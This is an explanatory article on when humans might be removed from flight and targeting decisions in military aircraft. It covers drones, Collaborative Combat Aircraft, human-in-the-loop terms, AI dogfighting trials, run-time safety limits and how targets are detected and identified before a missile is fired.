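# When might humans be removed from flight and targeting decisions in military aircraft?

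## What does removing the human from a military aircraft mean?

Air forces have used uncrewed aircraft, which fly with nobody aboard, for decades, at first mostly for reconnaissance and later also for attack. Crews on the ground have steered the armed ones over radio and satellite links. In newer designs, software does most of the flying, but people still choose the missions, order the attacks and look after the aircraft between flights. "Removing the human" can refer to any of those jobs, so people who disagree about when, or whether, it will happen may have different jobs in mind.

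### Nobody aboard, somebody in charge

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American propeller-driven drone that became operational in October 2007, is a *remotely piloted aircraft*, meaning that nobody is aboard and a pilot on the ground flies it over a data link. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet describes a basic crew of two, who work in a ground control station. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second airman operates the sensors and guides the weapons. In the arrangement the fact sheet describes, a crew at a station near the runway handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The Air Force also counts the maintenance crews as part of the system.

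An *autonomous aircraft* has software that chooses how to carry out a task without continuous human control. The main American example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that fights alongside crewed fighters. The US programme for these jets is also called CCA. It has two designs so far, Anduril's FQ-44 Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance. (A "Y" before either designation marks a prototype.) Both won approval for production in June 2026, at about a third of the price of an F-35A fighter, which costs around $83 million (Breaking Defense, *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). The Air Force plans for 500 or more CCAs by 2032 (Rogoway, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, 2026).

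A person commands a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) by giving it instructions rather than steering it with a stick. In the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), Major General Scott Jobe, then in charge of requirements at Air Combat Command, said software would handle takeoff, plan the route and fuel, fly the jet to a patrol area and circle there. A fighter pilot would then "take custody" of the jet, or take command of it, and tell it, for example, to fly in formation, with spacing and other limits already set. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time, according to Trevithick's *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (2026). The person in command need not be in the air. In August 2026, the U.S. Air Force finished its first evaluations of a portable command post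 for CCAs.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, divides the software into flight autonomy, the safety-critical code that keeps the aircraft in the air, and mission autonomy, which carries out tactics and tasks. According to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, the two are separated so that engineers can rewrite or replace the mission software without touching the flight controls. A long record of safe flights is therefore weak evidence of how well the aircraft handles tactics, because different code controls them.

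### One sortie, decision by decision

Arguments about how much a person still does often use three phrases. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot take a given action, such as firing, until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts with no person able to approve or stop the action in time. DiNapoli (2026) grants that the image of a loop is appealing because it describes the relation between people and automated processes so simply, in *The End of the Loop*, a law article that argues for meaningful human control.

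These phrases are a bit too simple for a whole aircraft, because each describes a person's part in one decision and a *sortie* (one flight by one aircraft, from take-off to landing) contains many. For example, a jet on air-defence duty patrols a stretch of sky and attacks hostile aircraft that enter it. The table splits its sortie into eight decisions and gives the person's part in each.

| Decision | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
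|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Orders the take-off | Watches a take-off that software began and can abort it | Learns afterwards that the jet has gone |
| Route | Approves the path before the jet flies it | Follows the path on a screen and can redraw it | Has no means of changing the path |
| Manoeuvre | Approves each turn or climb | Lets software turn and climb, and can call the jet off | Cannot react before the manoeuvre is over |
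| Detect | Confirms each radar contact before software tracks it | Lets software build the tracks and deletes false ones | Sees none of the tracks |
| Identify | Declares the track hostile | Reads the software's label and can change it | Has no chance to correct the label |
| Fire | Orders the shot or consents to it | Can veto a shot that software has chosen | Cannot stop the shot in time |
| Break off | Gives the order to leave the fight | Lets software decide when to leave and can overrule it | Finds out when the jet turns up, or fails to |
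| Land | Clears the jet to land | Watches the autopilot and can take over | Plays no part until the engine stops |

The same aircraft will usually fall in different columns for different rows of the table. A pilot who had to approve every turn would lose a close fight, so manoeuvre tends to move to the right of the table early. *Weapon release*, the decision and command to fire a missile or drop a bomb, is the function that armed forces are most reluctant to automate.

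The first missile shot from a CCA, which the Air Force announced in July 2026, combined human and software control. According to Anduril's account, quoted by Breaking Defense, the jet took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the company's software took in a target track, the running record of where an object is and where it is heading. An operator then ordered the jet to attack, and it fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. That puts a human in the loop on the "fire" row. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". In the same release, General Dale White, who manages the service's major weapons programmes, says that the jets can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person consents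 to the shot and software then carries it out. The target was digital, so nobody had to tell a real enemy aircraft from an airliner. The shot is therefore evidence about launching a missile on command, but about little else on the list.

An order to fire also depends on the steps listed above it. If software has found the track and labelled it hostile, the person who approves the shot controls only the last step and may know nothing about the target except what the software displays.

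The boundaries between the three terms are also unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress, applies "human in the loop" to weapons that engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the pilot after launch. By this definition, a pilot is in the loop whether they select one aircraft or select a group and leave the rest to the missiles.

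Whether an operator is on the loop or out of it can depend on how much time they have to intervene. Two jets flying at each other, each at 300 metres a second, close six kilometres in ten seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to read the screen and cancel an attack is on the loop when the jets are sixty kilometres apart but out of it when they are five kilometres apart, even with the same software and rules. Jamming the data link also puts the operator out of the loop, at any distance. The campaign group Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even if a person formally oversees it, when that supervision is very limited. Even officials mix the terms. In the 2022 briefing Jobe promised a human "in the loop for the foreseeable future" before any attack, and moments later a human "in or on the loop". Only the second promise allows a jet that fires unless somebody objects.

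### The squadron and the hangar

If software filled every row of the right-hand column, no people would take part in the sortie, but a large organisation would still support it.

A *squadron* is a unit of typically one to two dozen aircraft and the people who plan, fly, support and command their missions. Its decisions start before any jet takes off and include which missions to take on, which aircraft to send, in what order, and how much risk to run. Suppose a squadron has twelve jets ready and radar detects eight aircraft approaching. Sending all twelve gives the best odds against this raid but leaves none for the next. Good flying and shooting software aboard each jet does not settle that choice, which depends on missile stocks, what neighbouring units are doing and how many jets the commander is willing to lose. Jobe said that a main attraction of CCAs is the freedom to take risks nobody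 would take with a pilot aboard, but somebody has to decide how far to use that freedom.

Even far from any war, a drone flight requires planning and coordination that an autopilot landing the aircraft does not do. In a U.S. Air Force article, Lieutenant Colonel Zachary Clarke, who commands a Reaper squadron, described the work behind one satellite-controlled landing in South Carolina. It included coordinating with the civil aviation authority, the unit the aircraft left and the unit that received it, as well as preparing the flight plan and doing all the mission planning.

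Autonomy can even add jobs to a squadron. In 2022, Jobe asked whether a CCA unit would need a data scientist, a coder and a digitally skilled intelligence specialist to collect data from the jets' first flight in the morning and use it to improve their behaviour before that night's flight. Software could also plan the day's flying for a squadron whose jets all have human pilots, so planners might lose work to automation before pilots do.

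Maintenance is another separate job. Somebody must inspect the aircraft, diagnose faults, repair them and certify the aircraft as fit to fly. The first three tasks are mostly done with hands, eyes and instruments, while the person who signs the certification takes responsibility for the aircraft. The CCA programme has not begun to replace these people. When its Experimental Operations Unit, which develops tactics for the jets, ran an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards, airmen prepared and controlled every flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The exercise was partly meant to refine procedures for supplying and maintaining the jets away from their home base. On 30 November 2026, Rogoway listed ground handling among the problems that testers were still working on.

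A military aircraft can need fewer maintainers even when its maintenance has not been automated. A Reaper deployment used to take about 55 maintainers, with ground control stations and antennas, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that exercises have shown ten people can do it with a pallet and a half of equipment. Fewer people were needed because the autopilot could land the aircraft under a distant crew's supervision, so the equipment for landing it by hand could stay at home, along with the people who looked after that equipment. The ten who travelled still ran the engines and inspected the aircraft before and after each flight, and two avionics technicians learned tasks that normally belong to crew chiefs. Munguia explains in *SLR*, an Air Force article on the change, that maintainers now also start the aircraft from a portable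 control station and then pass control to the remote crew.

### Trial, routine use, permission

Even for a single task, "when will software do this?" has at least three answers: the date of a successful trial, the date when ordinary units routinely use software for the task, and the date when the law or the chain of command permits software to do it without a person. Forecasters often give one date without saying which of these they mean.

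Automated landing of the Reaper is a useful example because it is a modest step. In September 2018, General Atomics announced that the Air Force had completed the aircraft's first automated landing. *US Air Force Reaper UAS Performs First Automated Landing* (Ball, 2018) added that the programme was on track to field the system in autumn 2019. If a trial counts as removing the human, then the human was removed from landing the Reaper in 2018.

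Units took much longer to adopt the system. Rio Rosado's *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* reports that operational test pilots first tried it in February 2021, switching on a pre-planned profile and monitoring it. That August, an attack squadron of the 432nd Wing, a large Reaper unit in Nevada, used it on a routine training flight. Bernard's *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability* calls the squadron the first in the wing to do so. Another squadron at the same base, the 11th, kept teaching crews to land by hand and flew its last manual landings on 22 May 2025, more than six and a half years after the announcement. According to O'Shea's *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*, the squadron then retrained for complete missions and entered combat that October with the automatic system. "From a manpower perspective, we got a lot bigger," its director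 of operations said. Routine use therefore began in 2021 if the first routine training flight counts, or in 2025 if manual landings had to end first. Both dates are later than the forecast of autumn 2019, although "fielding" in a programme schedule may mean only that the equipment reaches a unit.

Landing with nobody in charge has not yet been permitted, so there is no date for it under the permission test. Munguia writes that aircrew still supervise every flight and ground operation and can intervene at once, and the training wing told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system needs a human crew for safety. The human has moved from flying the landing to supervising it, a role known as being "on the loop". Three forecasters in 2018 who said "this year", "the mid-2020s" and "not before 2027" could all have been right about the same landing, depending on which test each was using.

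The same tests apply at each level, and the evidence that would satisfy them differs a good deal.

| Level | Trial | Routine use | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sortie | Software completes a whole mission on a test range, from launch to landing | Ordinary squadrons fly such missions week after week | Rules let the jet make each decision, firing included, without a person |
| Squadron | Software chooses missions, aircraft and risks throughout an exercise | Units fight from its plans without a planner's review | A commander may leave those choices to software |
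| Maintenance | Machines inspect, diagnose and repair a jet in a demonstration | A base keeps its jets flying without mechanics | The airworthiness authority accepts a certificate that no person signed |

A weapon can be permitted before it is widely developed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without manual human control, and that such weapons are not yet in widespread development. The Air Force's promise that a person will decide every CCA shot applies only to that programme. It keeps a human in the "fire" row for now, but the service could drop it without any change in the law.

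## Can software fly a whole sortie?

Software can fly an aircraft from take-off to landing if nobody is trying to shoot it down, and has done so for decades. The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone that first flew in 1998, takes off, follows a stored route and lands by itself, while its operators work with a keyboard and mouse. A sortie against an opponent who reacts is much harder. The evidence on such sorties comes from simulators and test flights, and most of those flights carried a pilot in case the software went wrong.

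### Flights with no enemy

An ordinary autopilot works by feedback. It measures the error, meaning the gap between what the aircraft is doing and what it should be doing, and moves the controls to shrink it. A common version computes the control command *u* as

*u* = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂∫*e* d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*

where *e* is the error, for instance 100 metres below the chosen altitude. The first term responds to the error now, the second to error that has piled up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers pick the three constants, and they can calculate in advance whether the aircraft will settle at the right altitude or keep swinging above and below it. F-16 pilots already rely on a flight computer that works by feedback. The F-16 is unstable by design, which makes it agile, so the computer corrects the tail surfaces many times a second. A pilot who moves the stick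 is really sending that computer a request.

Feedback control can fly a delivery when given a list of places to go. From December 2011 to 2014, during the war in Afghanistan, the US Marine Corps used two uncrewed K-MAX helicopters to carry more than 4.5 million pounds (about 2,000 tonnes) of cargo on slings. People on the ground planned and watched the flights, and could steer by hand near the drop-off point. One helicopter crashed in June 2013 while delivering a load.

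Automation has progressed more slowly in cargo aeroplanes. In November 2023 the company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small freight aircraft, for about 12 minutes with nobody aboard and a remote pilot supervising. Early the next year another company, Xwing, flew a Caravan between bases during a U.S. Air Force exercise, but with a *safety pilot* aboard to take over if the software failed.

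Refuelling in flight needs more precision, because two aircraft have to connect through a hose. The X-47B, an experimental uncrewed Navy jet, plugged its probe into a tanker's hose in April 2015. In June 2021 Boeing's prototype of the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker, passed fuel to a Navy fighter, though the fighter's pilot did the delicate work of making contact. None of this work involves a weapon. People supervise it because of air-traffic rules and the consequences of a crash, so it could lose its human supervisors well before anyone settles the debate over letting software decide to kill.

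### Rules and rewards

In a fight, a stored route soon stops being useful, because where the aircraft should be depends on what the other aircraft does. One answer is to write rules. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) uses a simulated F-16 that follows a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules with an order of priority. The branches cover avoiding collisions, reacting to threats, patrolling, flying in formation and returning to base. An engineer can read the tree and see why the jet turned left, but somebody has to think of every situation beforehand.

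The alternative is *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error. The thing that learns is a *policy*, a function that takes in what the aircraft senses and puts out what it does next. (People in the field call the software that runs a policy an agent.) The policy flies a huge number of simulated fights. After each step it receives a number, the reward, and the training program adjusts it so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. The total it tries to make as large as possible, averaged over many fights, is

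*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward at the first step, *r*₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Nobody tells the policy how to get behind an opponent. It gets points for being there and loses points for hitting the ground.

Much of the work in training such software is choosing the rewards. When Dantas and colleagues rewarded each of two simulated jets for its own position, the jets pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered. When they gave both jets a single team score, Brazilian fighter pilots who reviewed the recordings recognised the kind of mutual support they train for. The comparison was informal, but it shows how a reward that seems sensible can lead to poor teamwork.

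Recent research tends to separate steering from tactics, much as the CCA programme separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) first trained three steering policies in simulated one-against-one fights: one to gain a good position, one to attack and one to get away. They then froze these policies and trained a "commander" policy, which doesn't steer the aircraft itself but uses data on the nearest aircraft to select which of the three will steer for the next moment. A companion paper, *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), reports that agents with a commander won 80% of simulated ten-against-ten fights. However, their opponents chose among the same three behaviours in fixed proportions,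 which no competent enemy would do.

Sun and Tan (2026) show in *BVR Sim* how much the steering layer matters. They built a simulator for combat beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with radar and missiles before the pilots can see each other. Their policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed every 0.4 seconds, and whether to fire. A conventional controller, different for each type of aircraft, turns those choices into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. Sun and Tan trained a policy on the F-16 alone, then moved it to four other aircraft. The same policy won 45.5% of its fights on average with a controller suited to each aircraft, and 13.2% without one. An air force that buys a new jet may therefore be able to keep some of its tactical software, but only after engineers have built a conventional controller for that jet.

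The two approaches can be combined. Dantas and colleagues replaced only the branch of their tree for engaging the enemy with a learned policy and left the rest as written rules. This keeps most of the system readable, and a cautious air force would probably accept it more readily than one large network controlling everything.

### Why a winner in the simulator can fail in the air

A policy trained in a simulator can become extremely good at flying the simulator's equations, but real gusts, sensors and control surfaces differ slightly from those equations, and the differences add up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) reports the size of this gap for small drones. Every learned controller still reached its target in real flight, but scored 35–60% worse than in simulation on a measure that penalises slow or sloppy settling.

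*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how engineers trained a controller in simulation to make a small winged drone intercept another aircraft. In the first real flights, the drone struggled to keep its target in view, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the controller or the vision system was at fault. They then removed the need for vision by giving the drone a virtual target, a point in the sky whose position it always had. The drone intercepted a stationary point in six engagements and performed well in eight against a moving one. This showed that the controller worked in real flight, so the engineers could look for the original problem in the drone's perception.

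Those flights also revealed an unplanned behavior. In training, each run ended when the drone reached its target, so the policy never learned what to do afterward. In real flight, the drone passed through the virtual target point and then turned aggressively to reach it again. This matters little on a small drone, but a fighter that did the same near another aircraft could kill someone.

Air combat adds an opponent, and a policy can learn to exploit that opponent's habits without learning to fight well in general. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work, since their enemy jets did not adapt. Their engagements also took place at a constant altitude, so the policy never had to climb or dive. In a separate experiment, they trained networks to copy a pilot's control movements from 30 simulator recordings. The best network explained 97% of the variation in the pilot's inputs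 when it had the aircraft's velocities and accelerations, but 67% when it had only basic readings such as altitude and angle. With the same reduction in data, the simplest network fell from 73% to 32%. A policy that performs well may therefore depend on data that a damaged or jammed aircraft would not have.

### Keeping a learned policy inside limits

Engineers can supervise a large neural network with a simpler program that they understand, which takes control when danger is close. This is usually called *run-time assurance*. They use it because nobody can yet prove, by inspecting the network, that it will never fly the aircraft into a hill.

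Its best-known military form already overrides human pilots in ordinary squadrons, but only to prevent crashes into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the U.S. Air Force began fielding on F-16s in 2014, compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain ahead. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that F-16s need it because hitting the ground is the leading cause of deaths in the aircraft, and hard turns can make pilots black out or lose their sense of direction. The software does not wait for approval, because an unconscious pilot cannot give it. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

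A sudden takeover is crude, though, and a jet in a fight may need to fly close to its limits on purpose. Singletary and colleagues built a gentler system called Guardrails. It needs a model of the aircraft, a limit and a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. Suppose the limit is a floor at 10,000 feet. Many times a second, the software predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now, and finds the lowest point on that predicted path. If the lowest point is well above the floor, the pilot's commands go through untouched. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes in the backup:

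command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

*λ* rises from 0 (the pilot has full control) to 1 (the backup has full control). When *λ* is 0.25, if the pilot commands 0 g and the backup commands 4 g, the jet pulls 1 g. The pilot feels resistance before the backup takes full control, and regains full control when turning away from the limit.

Singletary and colleagues tested software called Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force converted into a flying laboratory. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, Guardrails enforced limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the human pilot deliberately tried to break them. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations of a neural network under similar supervision, using a model of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis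 of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a hypothetical flight in which a neural network rejoins a formation inside such limits, with a human still ready to take over at any moment. According to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force's April 2026 flight tests on the X-62A included "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that their users set.

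Limits of this kind cover terrain, boundaries and stress on the airframe, but not tactics. A jet could stay within all of them and still fly into range of an enemy missile.

### From AlphaDogfight to real jets

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the finals of a contest called AlphaDogfight, in which eight teams entered software pilots for simulated F-16s. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, 5–0. The fights were one against one, with guns only, and the software always had the opponent's exact position. It often attacked head-on at very close range, which Air Force training rules forbid because the two aircraft might collide. The score is good evidence that software can aim better and react faster than a skilled human under those conditions.

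DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme next moved to a real jet, the X-62A, which learned agents first flew in December 2022. To get the agents from the simulator to the aircraft, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet of it at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but did not have to during the dogfights. The flights show that a learned agent can manoeuvre hard near a real aircraft without breaking the safety rules. DARPA did not publish who won, so the public cannot judge how well the agent fights.

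Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in VISTA, an AI-controlled fighter jet, mostly as a show of confidence. He rode in the front seat on 2 May 2024 (U.S. Air Force, *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*), and the jet flew at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed aircraft (Copp 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

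Europe's main trial started with combat beyond visual range. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew Helsing's agent, Centaur, three times in a Gripen E fighter. Centaur manoeuvred the jet in practice fights and cued the pilot when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit throughout, and three flights are too few to estimate how often the agent would win. But because the Gripen E is a production fighter and the X-62A is a one-off, the trial is better evidence that an air force could add such software to aircraft it already owns.

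In a later project called Have Remy, a Lockheed Martin agent flew the X-62A through manoeuvres for evading missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI*. The more important test came in April 2026, when an agent steered the jet towards a real T-38 training jet using live data from an onboard infrared pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. Earlier agents had been given their target's position, so this closed one of the larger gaps between tests and war. The flights ended at an "intercept position", without a fight, and had people aboard. A photograph in The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) shows a researcher and a squadron commander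 leaving for one of the missions.

### AIR and the F-16s of Project VENOM

DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), aims to develop software for fights beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. It uses a small group of F-16s from Project VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model). These are standard fighters with an added kit. DARPA (2026) says that their core software is unchanged and that a pilot can pass control to the AI and back with a switch.

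The modified F-16s made their first check flights in June 2026 and first flew under AI control a month later (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). On the first flight of DARPA's AIR programme, a test pilot took off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, handed control to the software and took it back to land, according to Aerospace America. So the most advanced American programme for AI air combat began with a human doing the take-off and landing, which software has long been able to do. The F-16 was built for a pilot, and DARPA is focusing its effort, with over $132 million spent so far, on the flying between take-off and landing.

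Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran AIR until July, told Aerospace America that the agents in DARPA's X-62A flights had "perfect" information. Agents on the VENOM jets have to work with the same sensors and the same gaps in knowledge as a human pilot. He added that all earlier DARPA and Air Force work on AI combat had involved some kind of simulation. That is slightly overstated, because the infrared intercepts had taken place in April, though the Air Force didn't announce them until a few weeks after he spoke. But he seems right on the larger point that nobody had yet required an agent to fight through the confusion that pilots face.

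The plan copies a human pilot's training. Agents begin with dogfights, then move to one-against-one fights at growing distances, two against two, and finally four against four. Valpiani said a new human pilot takes perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four against four. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare, the jamming and deception of their sensors and radios. According to DARPA's *AIR* page, the software will move from crewed F-16s to an uncrewed combat aircraft, and Valpiani said it would eventually go to the CCA programme.

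By autumn 2026 the programme was still near the start of that list. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems "routinely fly mock dogfights" within visual range and that combat beyond visual range is the next step. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, Valpiani's successor, calls going from one aircraft to several the "planned evolution". The X-62A will get a new radar and continue alongside the VENOM jets. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the aircraft's managers had hoped to choose three research ideas for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 but received more than 30, and that pilots stay aboard for safety.

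### What "fully autonomous" covered on three first flights

Uncrewed jets have no seat for a safety pilot, so they have to take off and land without one from their first flight. Three designs connected with the CCA programme have now flown, and the terms in their makers' announcements need some explaining.

General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew first, on 27 August 2025, in what the Air Force presented as the start of flight testing. In February 2026, the company announced a new milestone, a "semi-autonomous" flight in which people on the ground sent the jet its commands. The August flight was therefore probably a test of the airframe and its basic controls.

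Anduril wanted more autonomy in its first flight, and the YFQ-44A flew about two months later, on 31 October. A person pressed a button to begin the take-off. The jet then followed a preloaded plan, controlled its own throttle and control surfaces, and came back to land while an operator watched. In the previous section's terms, the human was in the loop for launch and on the loop for manoeuvre and landing. The flight left most of the aircraft's intended capabilities untested. Jason Levin, an Anduril vice-president, told FlightGlobal that the company uses flight testing to prove the jet's speed, "autonomy, stealth, range, weapons systems integration and more".

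Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A Talon Blue made what the company called a "fully autonomous" flight from Mojave, California, announced on 3 October 2026. *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48 Flies for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) lists taxiing, take-off, manoeuvres in the air and landing as autonomous. *Blue Talon packs high-level stealth in low-cost Loyal Wingman* (Szondy, 2026) describes "zero pilot input". The company has released few other details, including about who was monitoring the flight and what they could override. During taxi tests in the spring, a pickup truck followed the jet down the runway, "likely carrying safety observers", according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-48A Talon Blue Completes Autonomous Taxi Tests* (2026).

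The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates Northrop Grumman’s Talon prototype as YFQ-48A* calls the same aircraft "semi-autonomous". Both labels can be fair, because the maker's "fully autonomous" describes who moved the controls on one flight over a desert, while the Air Force's label describes how it intends to use the aircraft, with people giving the orders. The maker's claim about taxiing and landing does not mean that the jet could go to war by itself.

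Companies test the tactical software separately, often in aircraft with a pilot. On 15 April 2026, Northrop Grumman flew its Talon IQ testbed for three hours and switched between mission software from three companies during the flight, according to Janes. A test pilot flew the aircraft to altitude before handing control to the software.

### Solved, demonstrated and untested

In the table, "solved" stands for routine use and "demonstrated" for a successful trial in real flight.

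| Flight decision | Standing in December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Take off, follow a route and land with no enemy near | Solved | Permission to do it with nobody supervising |
| Pull up before hitting the ground | Solved, on crewed F-16s | Little |
| Join up with another aircraft to refuel | Demonstrated | Routine use |
| Manoeuvre against one aircraft at close range | Demonstrated | Published results against good pilots |
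| Find and approach a target with the jet's own sensors | Demonstrated | A target that hides, jams or shoots |
| Manoeuvre against one aircraft beyond visual range | Demonstrated, on three Gripen flights | Enough flights to measure how often it wins |
| Fight beyond visual range in a group | Simulation only | The later stages of AIR |
| Carry on, or break off, under jamming and deception | Untested in public trials | Nearly everything |

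Only the simplest of these systems have been used in war. Global Hawks and K-MAX helicopters flew wartime missions, but their software followed routes and did not fight. The X-62A, the VENOM F-16s and the CCA prototypes have flown only in tests and exercises.

Moving from "demonstrated" to "solved" takes many flights. Even if all 27 of the X-62A's intercepts succeeded and no failures were left out, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten, with 95% confidence, assuming the intercepts were independent and similar. To show with the same confidence that the software fails less than once in a thousand intercepts, the Air Force would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure. At the April pace of 27 intercepts in eight flights, that would take nearly 900 flights. Simulation can replace some of them, but only as far as engineers trust the simulator. Even then, the result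 would apply only to intercepts of a T-38 that was not trying to escape.

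## Can software decide when to fire?

Software already detects a target, tracks it and guides a missile to it. Since November 2025, uncrewed jets in Turkey, Australia and the United States have also launched missiles. In every case where it is publicly known who gave the order to fire, a person did. The main technical obstacle to letting software give that order is determining whether an object on radar is an enemy.

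### From radar echo to impact

In a crewed fighter today, software detects and tracks targets and guides the missile as it homes in. People apply the rules on using force and decide whether to fire. Both software and people help identify targets.

Suppose a fighter points its radar at an aircraft 80 kilometres away. The receiver picks up an echo, mixed with noise and reflections from hills, rain and birds. Software treats anything stronger than a set threshold as a possible target. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false targets but makes the radar miss more faint aircraft. Engineers choose the threshold in advance, and nobody approves individual detections because there are far too many.

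Software then joins the detections from successive sweeps into a track. In a simple version, it predicts where the aircraft should be by the next sweep and corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

new estimate = predicted position + *K* × (measured position − predicted position)

*K* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurements are more accurate. If the prediction is 60 kilometres, the measurement is 61 kilometres and *K* is 0.4, the new estimate is 60.4 kilometres. When two aircraft cross paths, the software may swap their tracks. This error matters a lot for firing, because a pilot who approved an attack on one aircraft will then be attacking the other.

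A track shows an aircraft's position and speed but not who owns it. The best-known way to identify the aircraft is to send a coded radio question, which a friendly military aircraft answers automatically with the right code. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Airliners broadcast civil codes, but an enemy can copy those. Software and crews therefore also consider where the aircraft took off, whether it is following an air route, what radar it is using and how its engine blades alter the radar echo. Software can combine these clues and propose a label, but a person usually declares the track hostile.

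*Rules of engagement* are orders that state when, where and against whom force may be used, and they can forbid firing even on a hostile aircraft. Some are easy to program, such as a ban on firing across a border, but others require judgement. If the rules allow an attack on any aircraft that shows hostile intent, somebody has to decide whether a jet turning towards a tanker is attacking it or is off course. Pilots and commanders make that decision today, often using information that never reaches the aircraft's computer, such as news that a ceasefire is about to start.

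Before weapon release, the fire-control computer calculates whether the missile can reach the target, and the pilot decides whether to fire. The AIM-120, which most of the jets discussed below carried, then flies towards a point where its computer calculates it will meet the target, and can take corrections from the launching aircraft on the way. Near the end, it switches on its own small radar and steers towards an echo that no person has chosen. If the wrong aircraft has flown into the area the missile is searching, the missile may hit it.

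### Missile shots by uncrewed jets

Drones have carried air-to-air missiles for more than twenty years. TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* reports that a Predator, an older remotely piloted aircraft, was armed in an urgent programme in 2002 and fired a heat-seeking missile at an Iraqi MiG-25, which then shot it down. A Reaper destroyed a target drone in a 2017 test. In 2024 a Reaper tried to intercept an object off the coast of Yemen that nobody had identified, so human control doesn't guarantee that anyone knows what the target is. The recent tests instead used jets with much more autonomy and radar-guided missiles for use beyond visual range.

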